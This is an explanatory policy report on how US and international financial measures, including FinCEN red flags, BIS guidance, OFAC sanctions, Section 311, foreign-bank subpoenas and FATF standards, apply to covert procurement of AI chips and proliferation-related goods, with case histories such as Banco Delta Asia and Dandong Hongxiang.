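In November 2023, FinCEN and BIS introduced a second term, "FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT", for suspected evasion unrelated to Russia, such as the diversion of chips to China. In the accompanying notice, the agencies asked banks to review any descriptions of goods they had, and named AI chips and graphics processing units among the technologies that deserve scrutiny. According to FinCEN (2023), the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, a group of investigators and prosecutors led by BIS and the Justice Department, would prioritize cases involving advanced semiconductors.

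Some of the red flags the notice lists are visible in an ordinary payment, while others take documents or research to detect, and most have innocent explanations.

| Red flag | What a bank needs to see it | A possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A payment from a country scheduled to pay suddenly comes through a different country or company | The earlier payment instructions | The buyer changed banks or pays through a group company |
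| The payment comes from a known transshipment point | The payment message | Many honest distributors work from trading hubs |
| The buyer has little or no web presence | An internet search | The firm is small or new |
| The goods do not fit the buyer's business | A description of the goods and knowledge of the buyer | The buyer is entering a new market |
| The buyer pays far above the market price | The invoice and a reliable price | The goods are scarce or the order is urgent |
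| The listed recipient is a trading company, mail centre or logistics firm | Shipping documents | The firm is storing or forwarding the goods for someone else |

The notice's flag most directly relevant to AI accelerators covers open-account trade in which payments go through a transshipment country, the payment memo mentions a sensitive technology, or both. A memo that reads "IT equipment" would not meet the memo criterion.

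There is apparently no public count of how many bank reports have carried the global term, or of how many of those concerned chips. In June 2026, FinCEN's list of published analyses had only the 2023 Russia study under export-control evasion, apart from a separate study of Iranian shadow banking.

### General Prohibition 10

Even after filing a SAR, a bank could be liable for continuing to handle a customer's payments. General Prohibition 10 of the Export Administration Regulations, on which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) issued guidance in October 2024, forbids anyone to finance or otherwise service an item subject to those regulations with knowledge that a violation has occurred, is about to occur or is intended. It applies regardless of nationality or location, so a bank in Hong Kong that has no duty to file American SARs could still breach it.

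"Knowledge" here includes awareness of a high probability that something is true. BIS may infer that awareness if a bank consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them.

Although BIS normally wants banks to consider all the circumstances, it singled out four red flags that may be enough to establish knowledge:

- a customer refuses to give details such as the end user, the end use or the company's ownership;
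- the name of a party matches or resembles one on a restricted-party list;
- a party shares premises with a company on the Entity List or OFAC's main sanctions list, or uses an address that BIS considers a high diversion risk;
- a payment due from a country of concern is rerouted at the last minute through another country or company.

BIS recommends that a bank stop dealing with the parties if it finds one of these red flags after a payment and cannot resolve it. The bank might resolve the flag by confirming that the goods are outside the regulations or by getting a copy of the export licence from its customer. BIS does not confirm to third parties that a licence exists, but a bank with the application number can track the application's status online. Banks may generally rely on what customers tell them unless they have reason to think it false.

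BIS expects banks to check much less before a payment goes through. It accepts that they usually lack the information to assess each transaction, and does not expect them to look for red flags in real time. It does recommend real-time name screening for cross-border payments that are likely to involve exports. This screening covers people barred from export transactions, certain military-intelligence bodies, and part of the Entity List, including entries connected with weapons of mass destruction and some that face wider controls on foreign-made goods. Banks should check the parties they already know about, including the payer and payee in a payment message, but need not ask for more names just to screen them.

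Reviewing payments after they are made could work reasonably well against a repeat buyer, because a bank that notices a problem with the first payment can refuse the second. But a front company formed for one bulk purchase could have its servers before the bank notices.

After a bank files a SAR, BIS may give it enough further information to establish the bank's knowledge of an export violation. The bank must then avoid servicing such exports, if necessary by closing the account. The bank also learns whether its suspicion was right, which it would otherwise rarely find out. However, the buyer may move to another bank, which has to start without this information.

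The BIS guidance created no new legal duties, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. BIS issues guidance on export control best practices for financial institutions* (2024), though Paul Weiss (2024) reads it as apparently the first formal signal that BIS might act directly against banks under the export regulations. The prohibition is old, but a few years earlier the usual understanding was that BIS was not looking for cases against banks. Paul Weiss expected many institutions to need substantial effort to follow the recommendations in full.

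### Lighter duties in 2026

Since then, the US government has moved to reduce what it asks of banks and companies. In April 2026 FinCEN and three other agencies proposed that banks allocate their anti-money-laundering resources by risk, and the Federal Reserve made a matching proposal in July. Banks would have to include FinCEN's priorities in their risk assessments. Under the Federal Reserve's version, supervisors would focus more on "significant or systemic" failures and less on isolated or technical ones.

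The argument for this is fairly strong for procurement, because an analyst who spends the day documenting why harmless alerts are harmless has less time to ask why a small trading company needs so many servers. The risk is that export-control evasion makes up such a small share of bank reports that a bank could sensibly assign its staff to other work. Much would depend on the priorities FinCEN sets and on whether examiners ask about exports. The changes were still proposals as of Morrison Foerster's late-October newsletter.

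In November FinCEN withdrew a six-year-old proposal to significantly lower the threshold for collecting and passing on identifying information in cross-border transactions and to apply the requirements to cryptocurrency, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. A lower threshold would have added records of small transfers, at a cost to every institution that handles them, but would have made little difference to an $8 million payment. Investigators lose more from the withdrawal if a buyer splits its funding into small amounts or moves it in crypto before paying a supplier by ordinary transfer.

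The change to company ownership records is more contentious. The Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in January 2021, required most small companies to tell FinCEN who ultimately owned or controlled them. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted American companies through a temporary rule. On 11 August 2026 the U.S. Department of the Treasury announced in *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* that the exemption was permanent and that FinCEN would delete information it already held on US persons. Certain foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners, but not their American ones.

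Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the requirement burdensome for "millions of law-abiding business owners" and said removing it would not compromise national security. Nearly every company that filed was presumably honest, so a large number had to file for each record that was useful. A careful procurement agent could also lie or name a willing relative as the owner.

Two local prosecutors, from Minnesota and Arizona, argued in a lawsuit over the planned deletion of roughly 15 million records that the government cannot know beforehand which records it will need, according to CBS News' *Musk said he'd "look into" a corporate disclosure law*. Twenty states and the District of Columbia had already sued on 27 October. They allege that FinCEN's exemptions remove more than 99.9 percent of the companies that would otherwise report, according to the National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN’s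 Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions* (2026). A Treasury spokesperson told CBS News that the department had weighed the costs to small businesses against the benefit to national security.

For covert procurement, the effect of the loss depends on where the front company is. The front company in the server example is foreign and has no reason to register in the United States, so its owner would never have been in FinCEN's database. A buyer could instead set up an American company, order the servers as a domestic customer and export them later. With the database, investigators could have looked up that company's declared owner without first finding its bank, and even a false name might have led them to other companies registered under the same name. The bank may still have an owner's name on file, but investigators would need to know which bank to ask.

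The exemptions remain in force while the cases proceed. FinCEN plans to finish the deletion by February 2027, and Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026) found it unclear whether the work had already begun. If the states win after that, American companies may have to report again, but any shell company that has dissolved by then will not file.

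## Treasury sanctions and the power over correspondent accounts

A suspicious activity report contains only what a bank noticed. The US government can also compel banks, including many foreign ones, to hand over records, and it can freeze a buyer's dollars or cut a foreign bank off from dollar clearing. These powers depend heavily on correspondent accounts, because an American bank that holds one for a foreign bank must obey American law even if its client objects.

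### Designation under Executive Order 13382

*Executive Order 13382* (Bush, 2005), the main US financial sanction against weapons proliferators, froze the American assets of eight organisations in June 2005: three from North Korea, four from Iran, and Syria's Scientific Studies and Research Center. The Secretary of State can add to the list any foreign person whose activities have materially contributed to the spread of weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, or risk doing so. The Treasury Secretary can add anyone who has supported such activity or a listed person, and anyone whom a listed person owns, controls or uses as an agent.

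Treasury can extend sanctions along a chain of payments. Once it has sanctioned a North Korean bank, it can sanction a trading company for moving that bank's money, without showing that the company ever bought a missile part. It can then sanction whoever helped the trading company.

Officials, not a jury, decide whether the evidence supports a designation. They can rely on classified intelligence, and a court hearing a challenge normally defers to them if the record supports the decision. A pattern of payments too weak for a prosecution might well be enough for a designation. In February 2006, OFAC's director, Robert W. Werner, told a House subcommittee that Treasury's Office of Intelligence Analysis gave considerable support to designations under the order (*Testimony of Robert W. Werner*).

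A designation binds Americans and anyone in the United States, but the government does not take ownership of what they freeze. If the front company in the server example were on the list, the American correspondent bank would have to hold the company's $8 million, and neither the company nor the reseller could get the money. The order requires no advance notice, because an owner who was warned could move the funds at once.

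American law cannot directly freeze an account that the front company holds in its own country. Foreign banks often close such accounts anyway to avoid trouble with the American banks that clear their dollars.

### Companies that a listed person owns

OFAC's 50 percent rule extends the freeze to unlisted companies. An entity is blocked if one or more listed persons together own at least half of it, as summarised in Paul, Weiss' *OFAC Issues Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion*. OFAC has added stakes together since August 2014, when it reversed its earlier position, according to Crowell & Moring's *OFAC Changes Its Mind on Aggregate SDN Ownership*. A company is now blocked if two listed people each own 25 percent of it.

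The rule also applies through layers of companies. If a listed person owns half of one company and that company owns half of another, OFAC treats both as blocked, even though multiplying the stakes gives the person only a 25 percent interest in the second.

The rule remains in force, but where it applies has become less clear. OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026), an advisory issued on 31 March that lacks the force of law, concerns listed people who give up property only on paper. It suggests checking whether the price was commercially reasonable, whether the recipient was a relative or associate, and whether the transfer was close in time to the designation. In one of its examples, the Russian businessman Vladimir Potanin moved a Cypriot company to four Liechtenstein foundations, each benefiting one of his minor children. OFAC concluded that he still had an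 interest in the foundations and stopped their money from passing through American banks.

Davis Polk, a law firm, sees a tension between this approach and the 50 percent rule, because OFAC has also treated a trust as blocked when a listed person could direct it without owning half. A compliance officer can add up shareholdings. Deciding whether a nephew is taking instructions is much harder, though a mistake can be expensive: in June 2025 OFAC imposed a penalty of about $216 million on GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm that had managed a listed oligarch's investment through his nephew. (The firm knew who the nephew was acting for, and it had also failed to comply with an OFAC subpoena.)

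In practice, a bank can apply the rule to covert procurement only if it knows who owns the company. A front company secretly owned by a listed missile manufacturer is already legally blocked, but its payments will clear until somebody discovers the link.

### Section 311 and Banco Delta Asia

Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act lets Treasury act against foreign banks through their correspondent accounts at American banks. Treasury must first find reasonable grounds to conclude that a bank, a country or a type of transaction is a "primary money laundering concern", and it can use classified information to do so. It can then impose any of five special measures on American financial institutions. Four require them to keep records or collect information about transactions, beneficial owners and the people using particular accounts. The fifth prohibits or restricts the foreign bank's correspondent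 accounts. A bank that loses its last American correspondent can no longer clear dollars in its own name, although Section 311 doesn't freeze its assets.

In September 2005 Treasury announced such a finding against Banco Delta Asia, a small family-owned bank in Macau. It alleged that the bank had served North Korean agencies and front companies for more than twenty years, accepted large cash deposits that included counterfeit dollars, and helped its clients avoid scrutiny. Treasury had only proposed to cut off the bank's correspondent accounts, but depositors withdrew about a third of the bank's deposits within days. Macau's government took over the bank's management and froze about $25 million in some fifty accounts linked to North Korea.

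The bank's records only partly matched Treasury's initial account. After reviewing them with Macau's help, Treasury said in March 2007 that the bank had concealed who was sending some payments and had handled large transfers with no apparent lawful purpose. Ernst & Young, which Macau's authorities hired to audit the bank, found weak controls but did not establish that the bank had put counterfeit notes into circulation. Some of the frozen money may also have been legitimate. About $7 million belonged to Daedong Credit Bank, a foreign-run bank in Pyongyang whose British manager insisted that its business was lawful, although Treasury imposed sanctions on Daedong in 2013.

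The sum was tiny compared with a state budget, yet North Korea made its return a condition of progress in talks on its nuclear programme. Banks elsewhere also reduced their North Korean business without being ordered to. This is good evidence that banks fear losing access to dollars, but much weaker evidence that threatening this access constrains a weapons programme. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006, while the money was still frozen.

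Treasury made the ban on correspondent accounts for Banco Delta Asia final in March 2007, just as American diplomats were agreeing to release the North Korean money held there. No commercial bank wanted to handle the money, so in June the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and Russia's central bank had to transfer it to a bank in the Russian Far East. North Korea shut down its Yongbyon reactor the following month. FinCEN did not withdraw its finding against Banco Delta Asia until 2020.

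### Dandong Hongxiang

In August 2009 OFAC designated Korea Kwangson Banking Corporation, a North Korean bank, under Executive Order 13382. According to American prosecutors, Dandong Hongxiang Industrial Development, a trading company in the Chinese border city of Dandong, had dealt openly with the bank until then. Prosecutors allege that the company then created or acquired front companies to keep making dollar payments that the bank financed or guaranteed. The front companies were registered in places such as the British Virgin Islands, the Seychelles and Hong Kong.

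The case became public in September 2016, when the Justice Department unsealed criminal charges against the company, its owner Ma Xiaohong and three colleagues. The complaint described 22 front companies. The same day, the department sought forfeiture of money in 25 Chinese bank accounts and OFAC designated all five defendants. The department did not allege wrongdoing by the banks that had handled the payments.

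A month earlier, C4ADS, an American research group, and South Korea's Asan Institute had used trade records to count more than $500 million in trade between the company's parent group and North Korea over about five years. Some of it was in materials such as aluminium oxide, which has uses in uranium enrichment, but most was probably ordinary commerce, so the total shouldn't be read as the cost of a weapons programme. FinCEN later said that Dandong Hongxiang's front companies had made about $56 million in payments through American banks between 2012 and 2014, using accounts at one Chinese lender, Bank of Dandong.

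Chinese police opened their own investigation of Ma's business. Tracing that one trading company also helped lead FinCEN to use section 311 in 2017 to bar Bank of Dandong from American correspondent accounts. A federal grand jury indicted the company and the four individuals in July 2019. China has no extradition treaty with the United States, and the allegations have not been tested at trial.

### Secondary sanctions on foreign banks

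An ordinary sanction applies to Americans and to transactions with an American connection. A secondary sanction penalises a foreigner for dealings that need not involve the United States. Under an order that President Trump signed in September 2017, Treasury can penalise a foreign bank that knowingly handles a significant transaction connected with trade with North Korea or made for certain listed North Korean persons. Even a yuan payment between two Chinese companies could qualify. Treasury decides whether the bank knew and whether the transaction was significant, and it can then restrict the bank's correspondent accounts or freeze its American property.

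Treasury has used such powers sparingly, for example against Russia's Agrosoyuz Commercial Bank in 2018 over a transaction for a North Korean banker. The banks it has cut off over proliferation have generally been small or of limited importance to world trade. Excluding one of China's largest banks would disrupt payments for many legitimate companies, including American ones, and Chinese officials know this. The threat of exclusion is therefore probably less credible against the banks that handle the most trade.

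### Subpoenas to foreign banks

The foreign bank's own files are often more useful to an investigator than the payment message, because they include the account-opening papers and records of payments that never passed through New York. Investigators usually request these files through the other government, under a mutual legal assistance treaty or agreement. In December 2017, American prosecutors in a North Korean case instead subpoenaed three Chinese banks directly, because they had found China slow and usually unhelpful.

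Judge Tatel, writing for the appeals court in *In re Sealed*, described a defunct Chinese company that the government believed had been a front for a North Korean state entity. The company allegedly helped North Korea export hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of coal and other minerals, and the FBI said in a declaration that it had found no evidence the company ever did legitimate business. The company made and received dollar payments through the three banks' American correspondent accounts. The transactions took place between October 2012 and January 2015, according to China Justice Observer (2019).

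The subpoenas sought documents missing from the American records investigators already had: signature cards, account statements, and papers for deposits, withdrawals and transfers from 2012 to 2017. The court's opinion withholds the banks' names, but Bloomberg Law's *Contempt Against Chinese Banks in N.K. Sanctions Case Is Upheld* (2019) reports that they appear to be China Merchants Bank, Bank of Communications and Shanghai Pudong Development Bank. All three said they were not under investigation. Bloomberg's *U.S. Probes Chinese Banks’ Role in North Korean Nuclear Arms* reported, citing the opinion, that prosecutors did not "currently" suspect the banks of knowingly breaking the law.

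The banks objected that Chinese law barred them from handing over records outside the treaty process. After two fruitless trips to China, American officials went to court in November 2018. China's Ministry of Justice promised to "promptly review and process" a formal request, but the district judge was not persuaded and ordered the banks to comply. They missed the 28 March 2019 deadline, and the judge held them in contempt and fined them $50,000 a day, according to Clifford Chance's *US court ruling against Chinese banks in sanctions case reaffirms government subpoena* (2019). A year of fines at that rate would total $18.25 million, which a large Chinese bank could easily pay. The fines were on hold during the appeal.

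The appeals court upheld the contempt orders on 30 July 2019. Two of the banks had accepted American jurisdiction when they opened branches in the United States. The third had only correspondent accounts there and received its subpoena under the Patriot Act. It argued that it had no real connection with Washington, D.C., where the case was heard, but did not argue that its connection with the country as a whole was too weak. Judge Tatel therefore did not have to test the lower court's view that correspondent accounts were a sufficient connection, and he left it standing. This makes the ruling a somewhat weaker precedent than the result suggests.

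At the time, the Patriot Act covered only records "related to" a US correspondent account. According to the summary in Justia's *In re* (2019), the court read this to include records of payments that never passed through such an account, if the payments served an enterprise devoted entirely to gaining access to dollars through one. The FBI's finding that the company had no legitimate business mattered a great deal. A front company that also sold office equipment to real customers might have fallen outside this reading.

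Congress removed much of that difficulty in section 6308 of the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020. Treasury or the Justice Department can now subpoena records of any account at a foreign bank that has a US correspondent account, wherever the bank keeps them. The records must be relevant to a civil forfeiture action, a section 311 investigation, or an investigation of a federal crime or a breach of the Bank Secrecy Act. The bank may not tell the account holder about the subpoena, and a court cannot quash it solely because it conflicts with foreign secrecy law. If the bank neither complies nor goes to court, the government can order American banks to close its correspondent accounts within ten business days.

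This power to compel is broad, but it may still be slow. When the appeals court ruled in 2019, the three banks had withheld the records for about twenty months, and the ruling did not itself give investigators any of them. A Chinese bank that receives a section 6308 subpoena today faces the same choice between breaking Chinese law and defying an American demand.

### Treasury's access to SWIFT data

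Treasury also has access to payment messages from SWIFT, under a programme that began after 11 September 2001 and became public in 2006. It subpoenas batches of messages from SWIFT and searches them for payments involving terrorism suspects. These messages would be very useful for finding front companies, because they cover payments between foreign banks in many currencies, including payments that no American bank sees.

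An agreement between the United States and the European Union, in force since August 2010, allows Treasury to use European payment data only to investigate terrorism and its financing. Europol, the EU's police agency, checks whether each request for data meets the terms. Before searching the data, an analyst needs existing information linking the subject to terrorism. The agreement also forbids data mining, so nobody may run a general search for new companies buying expensive electronics. A search for a procurement agent could be allowed if the agent also finances a terrorist group, but not if the agent only buys centrifuge parts or servers.

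### Cutting a network off or watching it

As soon as OFAC publishes a company's name, the network's members know that the government has found it. They can stop using its account and move to another firm. Investigators who had been reading the payments then lose their source, although the bank's past records remain.

There is fairly good evidence that designations push business to new names. After sanctions, Syria turned to cash and private businessmen. Dandong Hongxiang allegedly responded to the designation of a North Korean bank by hiding dealings it had previously conducted openly. The OFAC advisory also describes a company sanctioned for drug trafficking that reincorporated under another name, with new nominal owners, and kept operating. Each of these networks still had to spend time and money on the change, and some may have lost suppliers, but nobody has published a measure of the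 resulting delay.

A move can also expose people investigators didn't know about. A replacement company needs a director, an address, a bank account and starting money, and any of these may lead back to the old network. Dandong Hongxiang's alleged substitutes cleared dollars through American banks, which left records that helped prosecutors describe 22 companies. The Central Asian company in FinCEN's Russia study stood out because it had replaced earlier Russian payers. But these are networks that investigators found. A network that changed companies, currency and supplier all at once would probably not appear in any court file, so the public cases probably overstate how often a move exposes people.

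Watching also has a drawback, because the goods keep arriving. Suppose the front company in the server example places an $8 million order every two months. If investigators wait six months in the hope of identifying its other suppliers, they let through about $24 million worth of servers. Waiting could be sensible if the suppliers they find would otherwise have sold the network far more, but it would be a poor choice if the company had planned only those three orders.

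Investigators can lose less intelligence by collecting the records first and then acting against many companies at once, as the American authorities did in September 2016. The secrecy rule in section 6308 helps because a bank can hand over a customer's file without warning the customer. Investigators can also sometimes stop the goods while leaving the account open, although the buyer will presumably guess why the shipment disappeared.

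### Why the powers do not transfer automatically to chips

On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added seven companies to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over possible diversion of Nvidia chips to China. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion, according to Eastland and Diaz's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. BIS will apply a presumption of denial to licence applications to supply the listed companies, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026).

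The listing does not freeze Megaspeed's money. American banks can still process its payments for rent, salaries or goods outside the controls, as long as they do not knowingly finance an export violation. OFAC can block assets because an emergency-powers law lets the president freeze foreign property, whereas the export-control statute cited in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) authorises the regulation of exports, reexports and transfers of items.

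Even the dispute over the listing's effect is about goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, expects the listing to have almost no effect on Megaspeed's purchases of Nvidia processors. BIS left out a designation that extends controls to more foreign-made products, and Nvidia's processors mostly come from factories in Taiwan. The article counters that a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced accelerators wherever they are made. The article seems right about the most powerful chips, but chips below that rule's thresholds could still get through.

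An Entity List entry also extends to subsidiaries less readily than a designation does. In September 2025 BIS adopted its own 50 percent rule, the Affiliates Rule, which would extend licence requirements to foreign companies at least half owned by parties on the Entity List. It would also cover companies owned by certain parties on OFAC's list, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). BIS suspended the rule that November after a trade agreement with China, and has extended the suspension until 10 January 2027. For now, a listed company's new subsidiary does not automatically need a licence to buy the same servers. If the rule returns, it will restrict the subsidiary's purchases but won't freeze its money.

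Most of the financial powers need a legal trigger that chip diversion may not meet.

| Power | Could the government use it over diverted accelerators? |
|---|---|
| Executive Order 13382 | Only with evidence of a contribution to weapons of mass destruction or missiles, or of support for or ties to someone already listed |
| 50 percent rule | Only if listed persons own at least half of the buyer |
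| Section 311 | Only if Treasury finds a money laundering concern |
| Secondary sanctions | Only under an order or statute that covers the buyer or the trade |
| Section 6308 subpoena | Yes, if there is a criminal investigation and the foreign bank has a US correspondent account |
| SWIFT data | Only if the subject has a link to terrorism |

The president could declare an emergency and issue an order freezing the property of companies that divert chips to China. Sanctions against Russia offer a precedent. OFAC has designated many traders for supplying electronics to Russia, and a December 2023 order threatens foreign banks with sanctions if they handle significant transactions for Russia's military industry. No equivalent order seems to exist for chip diversion to China. One reason may be that Washington wants to protect a trade agreement, for which it has already suspended a milder measure,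 the Affiliates Rule. Congress has also concentrated on goods. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* describes three bills that would limit China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment. In December 2026, they passed the last committee stage needed to join the annual defence package.

Subpoenas are the exception, because wilfully breaking export controls is a federal crime. In the server example, prosecutors could demand the front company's account records from its foreign bank, including the $8.4 million that arrived from the end user. They would first need enough evidence to open a criminal investigation and would have to know which bank to ask.

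## The FATF standards on proliferation financing

The sanctions powers described so far belong to the United States. Most other countries freeze proliferators' assets because the UN Security Council requires it, and FATF checks whether they do. FATF adopted its current Recommendations in February 2012 and last updated them in June 2026 (FATF, 2012). The Recommendations are not a treaty, so FATF relies on mutual evaluations, in which experts from other countries grade a government's laws and practice, and on public lists of high-risk countries.

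### Freezing assets and assessing risk

Recommendation 7 requires countries to freeze the assets of people and organisations that the Security Council has listed over weapons proliferation. They must do so "without delay", ideally within hours of a listing. They must also stop anyone in the country from making money or other assets available to a listed party, directly or through others. The freeze covers assets that a listed party controls through somebody else, and landlords and exporters must comply with it as well as banks. The recommendation currently applies to the lists for North Korea and Iran.

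Even a listed person can evade sanctions for a while. A North Korean diplomat posted to France bought a flat in Paris in 2015 and rented it out. The UN listed him in 2017, but according to FATF he kept receiving the rent through intermediaries with accounts in several other countries. A European bank raised the alarm in 2019, and the rent then went into escrow.

In October 2020 FATF amended Recommendation 1 so that countries, banks, crypto businesses and certain professions, such as company service providers, must assess their proliferation-finance risk and act to reduce it. The amended Recommendation 2 requires agencies to coordinate and share information about this risk. That matters for covert procurement because knowledge of the goods and knowledge of the customer may be split between a licensing officer and a bank.

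However, the new duty is narrower than its name suggests. FATF defines the risk "strictly and only" as the chance that someone will breach, fail to implement or evade the freezes in Recommendation 7. A bank could assess this risk properly without asking whether its customers buy controlled goods for unlisted companies.

Recommendation 24 requires countries to ensure that their authorities can quickly find out who ultimately owns or controls a company. Since a 2022 revision, companies have had to hold this information themselves, and a public body must also hold it unless the country has an equally efficient alternative. The American exemption for domestic companies moves the United States away from this standard. The recommendation concerns money laundering and terrorist financing, but the same records could help expose a front company.

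A Dutch case in FATF's study suggests that a register may not be enough. Iranian citizens set up technology companies in the Netherlands with the help of an unlicensed company service provider. The provider registered companies, opened bank accounts and checked that at least half the directors were Dutch. Such providers divide their services among several legal entities, so the Dutch central bank has trouble recognising the business it is supposed to supervise. An investigator who looked up one of the technology companies might find accurate entries and still miss how the arrangement worked.

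### The wider duties of Resolution 1540

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every country to outlaw attempts by non-state actors to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and the financing of such attempts. Countries must also control exports of related materials and the financing of exports that would contribute to proliferation. The resolution has no list of names. In November 2022 the Council extended the mandate of the resolution's monitoring committee by ten years.

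FATF makes clear that these duties are separate from Recommendation 7. A government could therefore freeze every listed party's account and earn a good FATF rating while neglecting the financing of weapons-related exports by unlisted parties.

### How Iran left the standard and returned

Recommendation 7 follows the Security Council's lists, so its coverage of Iran has changed with the diplomacy. In 2006 Iran refused to comply with Resolution 1696, which required it to stop enriching uranium. The Council responded with Resolution 1737, the first of several to freeze the assets of people and organisations connected with the Iranian nuclear programme.

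In 2015, Resolution 2231 endorsed a deal under which Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The remaining UN asset freezes expired in October 2023. For almost two years after that, Recommendation 7 applied only to North Korea, although some countries kept their own sanctions on Iran.

Resolution 2231 also provided for the old resolutions to return 30 days after a party to the deal notified the Council of a serious breach, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany gave notice in August 2025. According to FATF's *Update Re application of UN Security Council Resolutions related to Iran*, published that October, six earlier resolutions came back into force at 8 pm New York time on 27 September. FATF added that they fall under Recommendation 7 and that countries are being assessed on that recommendation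 in mutual evaluations. Resolution 1737's activity-based bans also returned, though they remain outside the FATF standard.

Iran, Russia and China dispute this, arguing that the three European governments had broken their own commitments and had not followed the deal's dispute procedure, so their notice had no legal effect. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, but it could end up grading China, a full member, on sanctions that China considers void. A bank in a country that shares China's view may have no domestic order to freeze a listed Iranian company's account.

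At each of its plenary meetings in February, June and October 2026, FATF reminded countries of their duty to address proliferation-finance risks from Iran, according to *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA. FATF also urged countermeasures such as restricting branches of Iranian financial institutions. It goes further on North Korea, calling on countries to end correspondent relationships with North Korean banks.

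FATF keeps Iran on its high-risk list for other reasons, mainly its laws against terrorist financing and its reservations to two UN conventions. In October FATF acknowledged limited progress on a framework for handling foreign requests to freeze assets, but it still found fundamental deficiencies. If Iran ratified and implemented the conventions properly, FATF would consider suspending the countermeasures, but the UN asset freezes would remain.

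### The June 2025 study

Russia ended the mandate of the UN panel of experts that monitored sanctions on North Korea by vetoing its renewal in March 2024, according to WorldECR's *FATF warns of global gaps in controls against proliferation financing* (2025). Many governments had relied on the panel's twice-yearly reports to assess their risks. FATF then began its own study, which the US Treasury said contains 40 case studies and typologies involving Iran, North Korea and Russia.

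FATF reviewed existing literature, including the panel's reports, and asked governments for cases, risk assessments and intelligence products. It also consulted companies, researchers and civil society groups. The resulting collection reflects what governments knew and were willing to share, so although it is good evidence that a method exists, it is poor evidence of how common that method is. Nearly half of the governments that answered the questionnaire did not confirm whether they had vulnerabilities to proliferation finance, and six more concluded that they had none. Some governments rated their vulnerability as low partly because they had found no cases, but the absence of known cases is weak evidence of low vulnerability if they had not looked for any.

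The study groups the cases into four patterns, starting with the use of intermediaries. In 2022 a Portuguese company tried to export motors suitable for drones to Kazakhstan through a freight forwarder in the United Arab Emirates. It dropped the sale when the authorities asked about the destination. The following year it exported other security and defence goods, probably to Russia, through companies in Serbia and Hong Kong. The payments were ordinary bank transfers, but intelligence work brought the case to light.

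The second pattern is hidden ownership, and a case from Senegal reflects better on banks. A construction equipment company cashed an unusual number of cheques, worth more than €300,000. A financial institution looked into the company and found that its parent was in Pyongyang and on the UN list. The institution filed a suspicion report, and the authorities froze the company's assets. Here a bank clearly started the case, though it helped considerably that the parent was already listed.

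North Korea's Foreign Trade Bank allegedly hid its ownership on a much larger scale. In 2020, American prosecutors accused more than 30 people of using over 250 front companies to move at least $2.5 billion through US correspondent banks on its behalf. The defendants allegedly created a new company when trading partners grew suspicious of an existing one, and put coded references in their communications so that headquarters could track the money.

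The third pattern involves virtual assets, FATF's term for cryptocurrencies and similar tokens. The UN panel was investigating 58 suspected North Korean cyberattacks on crypto businesses, worth about $3 billion, that took place between 2017 and 2023. North Korean agents use brokers to convert the stolen tokens into ordinary money. In some cases the brokers send the proceeds to the bank accounts of front companies, which buy the goods.

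The last pattern involves shipping, and includes disguising vessels, switching off their tracking signals and moving cargo between ships at sea. Fuel transferred to North Korean ships at sea is often paid for in cash, so banks may not see the payment. A simpler method, which would work for many kinds of cargo, is to name a shell company as the recipient in the shipping papers and change the destination after the ship has left. A bank that checked the original papers would find them in order.

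Prosecutors in Taiwan investigated 11 cases involving breaches of North Korea sanctions between January 2017 and October 2022. Five ended in convictions, three ended in acquittals, and three were not prosecuted. The law requires proof that the suspect knew the trade was with a sanctioned party, and intermediaries make that hard to prove.

### What the 16 percent figure measures

When FATF (2025) announced the study in June 2025, it highlighted that only 16 percent of assessed jurisdictions had shown high or substantial effectiveness under Immediate Outcome 11, the part of a mutual evaluation that grades how well a country carries out the UN's proliferation-related asset freezes. Evaluators consider how quickly UN listings take effect, whether the authorities and banks find listed parties' assets, whether businesses understand their duties, and whether supervisors check that they comply. They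 then rate the country's effectiveness as high, substantial, moderate or low.

A separate grade measures whether the country's laws meet Recommendation 7. As of April 2025, 13 percent of the 194 jurisdictions were fully compliant, 41 percent were largely compliant, and 46 percent were only partially compliant or not compliant. More than half therefore had reasonably good laws, over three times the share that used them effectively.

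Ratings were much higher among FATF's own members. Of the 38 assessed, 45 percent earned one of the top two effectiveness grades, compared with 10 percent of the 156 jurisdictions that belong only to FATF's regional partner bodies. Because FATF's members include most of the largest economies, well-rated countries probably handle more than 16 percent of world payments, but a procurement agent can still choose to open an account in a country with a lower rating.

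None of these figures measures the detection rate, meaning the share of covert purchases that authorities found, because nobody knows how many took place. Immediate Outcome 11 grades countries, and the 16 percent counts each country equally, whether it handles millions of trade payments or very few.

Suppose a country had 20 covert purchases in a year. In two, the payer was on the UN list, and banks froze the money within hours. The other 18 payers were unlisted front companies, and their payments all went through. The country detected 10 percent of the purchases, but evaluators who knew only about the two freezes could reasonably give it a high grade. Evaluators should mark a country down if they learn that listed parties are operating through front companies there, but they can learn this only if somebody has found the companies.

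A grade can also be too low. A country whose customs officers regularly stop weapons-related shipments could still receive a low grade if new UN listings took weeks to become law.

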